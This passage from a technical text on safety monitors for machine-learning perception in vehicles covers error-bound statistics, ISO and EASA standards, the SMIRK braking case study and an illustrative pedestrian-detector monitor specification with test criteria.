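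For this reason, Bensalem and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A model-level guarantee limits the probability of failure over all possible next inputs, which is enough if a perception failure is unrelated to failures elsewhere. If failures are correlated, they recommend an instance-level guarantee, which limits the probability of an error on the current input.

Their proposed monitor uses boxes around internal values, as in the method of Henzinger and colleagues, but adds "negative" boxes around values that accompanied wrong results. Each box has its own error limit, based on the labelled examples inside it. One way to calculate the limit is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent examples, with confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the observed one by at most

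√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

At 95 per cent confidence, 500 examples in a box give a margin of 5.5 percentage points, and a margin of 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million. The inequality is very cautious when errors are rare. For a box with no errors among 500 examples, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 0.6 per cent, which is still six times the rate of one in 1,000 used above. Bensalem and colleagues also need to know how often future inputs will fall inside a box at all, and they leave combining the two calculations to future work.

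### Road-vehicle standards

ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between two elements if they are sufficiently independent and each satisfies the original requirement by itself. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or the monitor can receive an ASIL D requirement and the detector a QM requirement. A monitor that misses a fifth of the detector's errors doesn't satisfy the original requirement by itself, so decomposition does not justify the division by rates described above.

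The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. For software, it prescribes how developers should work but sets no acceptable failure rate, so it provides no value for e · m. Its requirements for freedom from interference and for a response within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) still apply to a monitor with a safety rating.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI systems, in January 2024. As a technical report, it offers information and contains no requirements. It discusses detecting when to switch away from an AI component and using a supervision function to keep the system within safe limits. Work then began on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide requirements.

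ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full international standard, and it covers safety measures during both development and operation. In slides from ten months before its publication, Bondavalli (2024) listed open questions under its name, including which safety metrics to measure and what numerical acceptance criteria to apply, and credited Burton of the University of York as the source. Because the slides predate the final text, they are not evidence of gaps in it. A carmaker still has to derive the limits for a particular braking function from its own hazard analysis.

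### Aviation guidance and proposed rules

In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists performance monitoring as part of AI assurance. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper sets no detection rate or false-alarm limit, and much of the monitoring it describes could mean tracking performance over weeks rather than deciding on each image.

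EASA gives more detailed guidance in its Concept Paper on AI. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them (Level 2). Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 for comment by 12 August, adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3), where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). If no human is present, the monitor's fallback can't be to hand over to a person. In its September paper, EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for a workable role with training, alerts, override and recovery.

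Two publications from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) are more specific about operating conditions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the ML component's ODD, with no critical gaps. According to a poster by Torens and Gupta (2025), certification guidance requires monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking whether they match the training distribution. The poster is a summary and carries less weight than the guidance itself, but it supports including an ODD monitor in an aviation design from the start.

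Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and described the notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA's September 2026 paper still presents the specifications as proposed.

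The aviation industry is developing its own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which covers the process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. The work is led by a joint group of the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists the group among EASA's collaborations and dates the agency's current phase of rulemaking and guidance to 2024–2027. A team that wants to cite ARP6983/ED-324 or ISO/IEC TS 22440 in a safety case should first confirm which edition is in force, because drafts can change.

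### SMIRK: performance requirements with an out-of-distribution check

Standards leave engineers to work out the requirements for a particular product, and companies rarely publish theirs. One exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system by Borg and colleagues that runs in a driving simulator. They released the software with a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its ML component is safe enough for a stated use. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring ML components, and deliberately kept the ODD small.

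Like the simple brake described earlier, SMIRK starts from a radar signal. When the radar reports an object on a collision course, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder checks whether the input resembles the training data. If the input does not, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

The safety case requires the network to recognise pedestrians when the radar predicts an imminent collision, and the component to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data. More detailed requirements limit missed pedestrians, false positives, misses in successive images and position errors, and set a minimum processing speed.

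The two parts protect against different hazards. The performance requirements on the network limit the number of pedestrians it misses. The out-of-distribution check prevents the car from braking sharply for something that is not a pedestrian, which could cause a rear-end collision. Because the check can veto a detection, a team that adopts this design has to measure the component's true positive rate with the check switched on. The team also needs evidence from real roads, since SMIRK's comes from a simulator and a small ODD.

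### A complete specification for the pedestrian detector

The following specification is for the pedestrian detector in the car's windscreen camera. Its ODD is daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 50 km/h. All the numbers are illustrative.

The specification counts encounters instead of images, because successive images are too similar to serve as independent tests. An encounter begins when a pedestrian is in the car's path within 40 m, and ends when the pedestrian leaves the path or the car stops. The detector fails an encounter if it misses the pedestrian in 12 successive images, which is 400 ms at 30 images a second. The braking function can bridge shorter gaps by tracking the pedestrian.

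At most one encounter in 1,000 may fail without a timely alarm. The detector may fail at most one encounter in 200, and the monitor may miss at most 20 per cent of those failures:

0.005 · 0.20 = 0.001.

| Item | Requirement (all values illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Assumption monitored | The detector does not miss a pedestrian in the car's path within 40 m for 12 successive images |
| Signals | Edge content of the image, and 64 values from a late layer of the network, averaged over the whole image |
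| Rate | Every image, 30 a second |
| Threshold | Flag the image if edge content is below 0.05 or the 64 values lie outside every stored box. Raise the alarm after 8 flags in the last 12 images |
| Missed failures | At most 20% of failed encounters without an alarm within 430 ms |
| False-alarm budget | At most one alarm in ten hours of driving inside the ODD without a detector failure |
| Resource budget | 32 KB of stored data, 400 KB of working memory, 0.2 W, and 2 ms of processing after the network finishes |
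| Response | Add radar reports to the braking function, slow to 30 km/h and keep using the detector's reports |
| Deadline | Verdict within 24 ms of the image's arrival, alarm within 430 ms of the start of a failure, fallback active within 800 ms |
| Monitor failure | Count a missing verdict as a flag. Start the fallback after three missing verdicts in a row or a failed self-test |

The monitor uses values for the whole image because the detector draws no bounding box around a pedestrian it misses. The software builds the monitor's own boxes from images, with and without pedestrians, on which the detector was right. Each of these boxes has a lower and an upper limit for each of the 64 values. At one byte per limit, 200 boxes fit in 25.6 KB. The working memory must also hold a greyscale copy of the 640 by 480 pixel image, which takes 307 KB. The edge calculation runs on another processor core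 while the network is busy, so only the box check adds to the response time. The network takes at most 22 ms and the check has a budget of 2 ms, for a total of 24 ms.

If at least eight of the first 12 affected images receive a flag, the alarm comes no later than

12 · 33.3 ms + 24 ms = 424 ms,

which is within the limit of 430 ms. Processing the alarm and switching to radar then bring the total to at most 800 ms, as in the earlier example with an FTTI of 1 s. The engineers have to confirm these times with all the car's other software running at full load.

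For the detection requirement, the team records 20,000 encounters that it did not use to build the boxes or set the thresholds, spread over many streets and drivers. If the detector fails in 80 of them, or 0.4 per cent, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.48 per cent, just within the detector's share of the requirement. The monitor passes if it misses at most nine of the 80 failures, or 11 per cent. With so few failures, ten misses would leave a true miss rate above 20 per cent plausible.

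The team can also check the combined requirement directly. Nine unreported failures in 20,000 encounters give an upper limit of 0.08 per cent on the rate of such failures, below the permitted 0.1 per cent. The separate limits are useful because they show whether the detector's supplier or the monitor's developers must improve their part.

The team tests the monitor for false alarms on 100 hours of continuous recordings from inside the ODD. The monitor may raise at most four, which gives an upper limit of 0.092 false alarms an hour. Five would put the limit above the permitted 0.1.

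A missing verdict counts as a flag, so that a monitor that often finishes late cannot appear reliable just because it raises few flags. If the monitor fails completely, the fallback starts after 100 ms and continues until the monitor has restarted and passed its self-test. The self-test uses stored images with known verdicts, including some that the monitor must flag. If the radar is unavailable as well, the car warns the driver and brakes gently to a stop, because the normal fallback would have nothing to rely on.

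*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that engineers cannot presume evidence for one configuration to remain valid after a material change. The specification therefore has rules for updates:

- The monitor stores the version number of the detector it was built for. If the numbers differ when the car starts, the fallback stays on.
- After any retraining, quantisation or change of camera, the team rebuilds the boxes, sets the thresholds again and repeats both tests.
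- The team compares e · m with the previous version's value and withholds the update if it has risen, even if the detector makes fewer errors.
- A change to the car's brakes, tyres or maximum load requires a new calculation of the stopping distance and the FTTI.
- If cars in service exceed the false-alarm budget for a month, the team investigates the cause and reviews the safety case.

The repeat tests become harder to pass as the detector improves. If a new version fails only 40 of the 20,000 encounters, the monitor can miss at most three of them if the team is to show that m is below 20 per cent. The team can record more encounters, or agree a larger m in exchange for a stricter limit on the detector. It also has to replace some of the recordings regularly, because developers who choose each new version by its results on the same 20,000 encounters gradually tune the detector to them.
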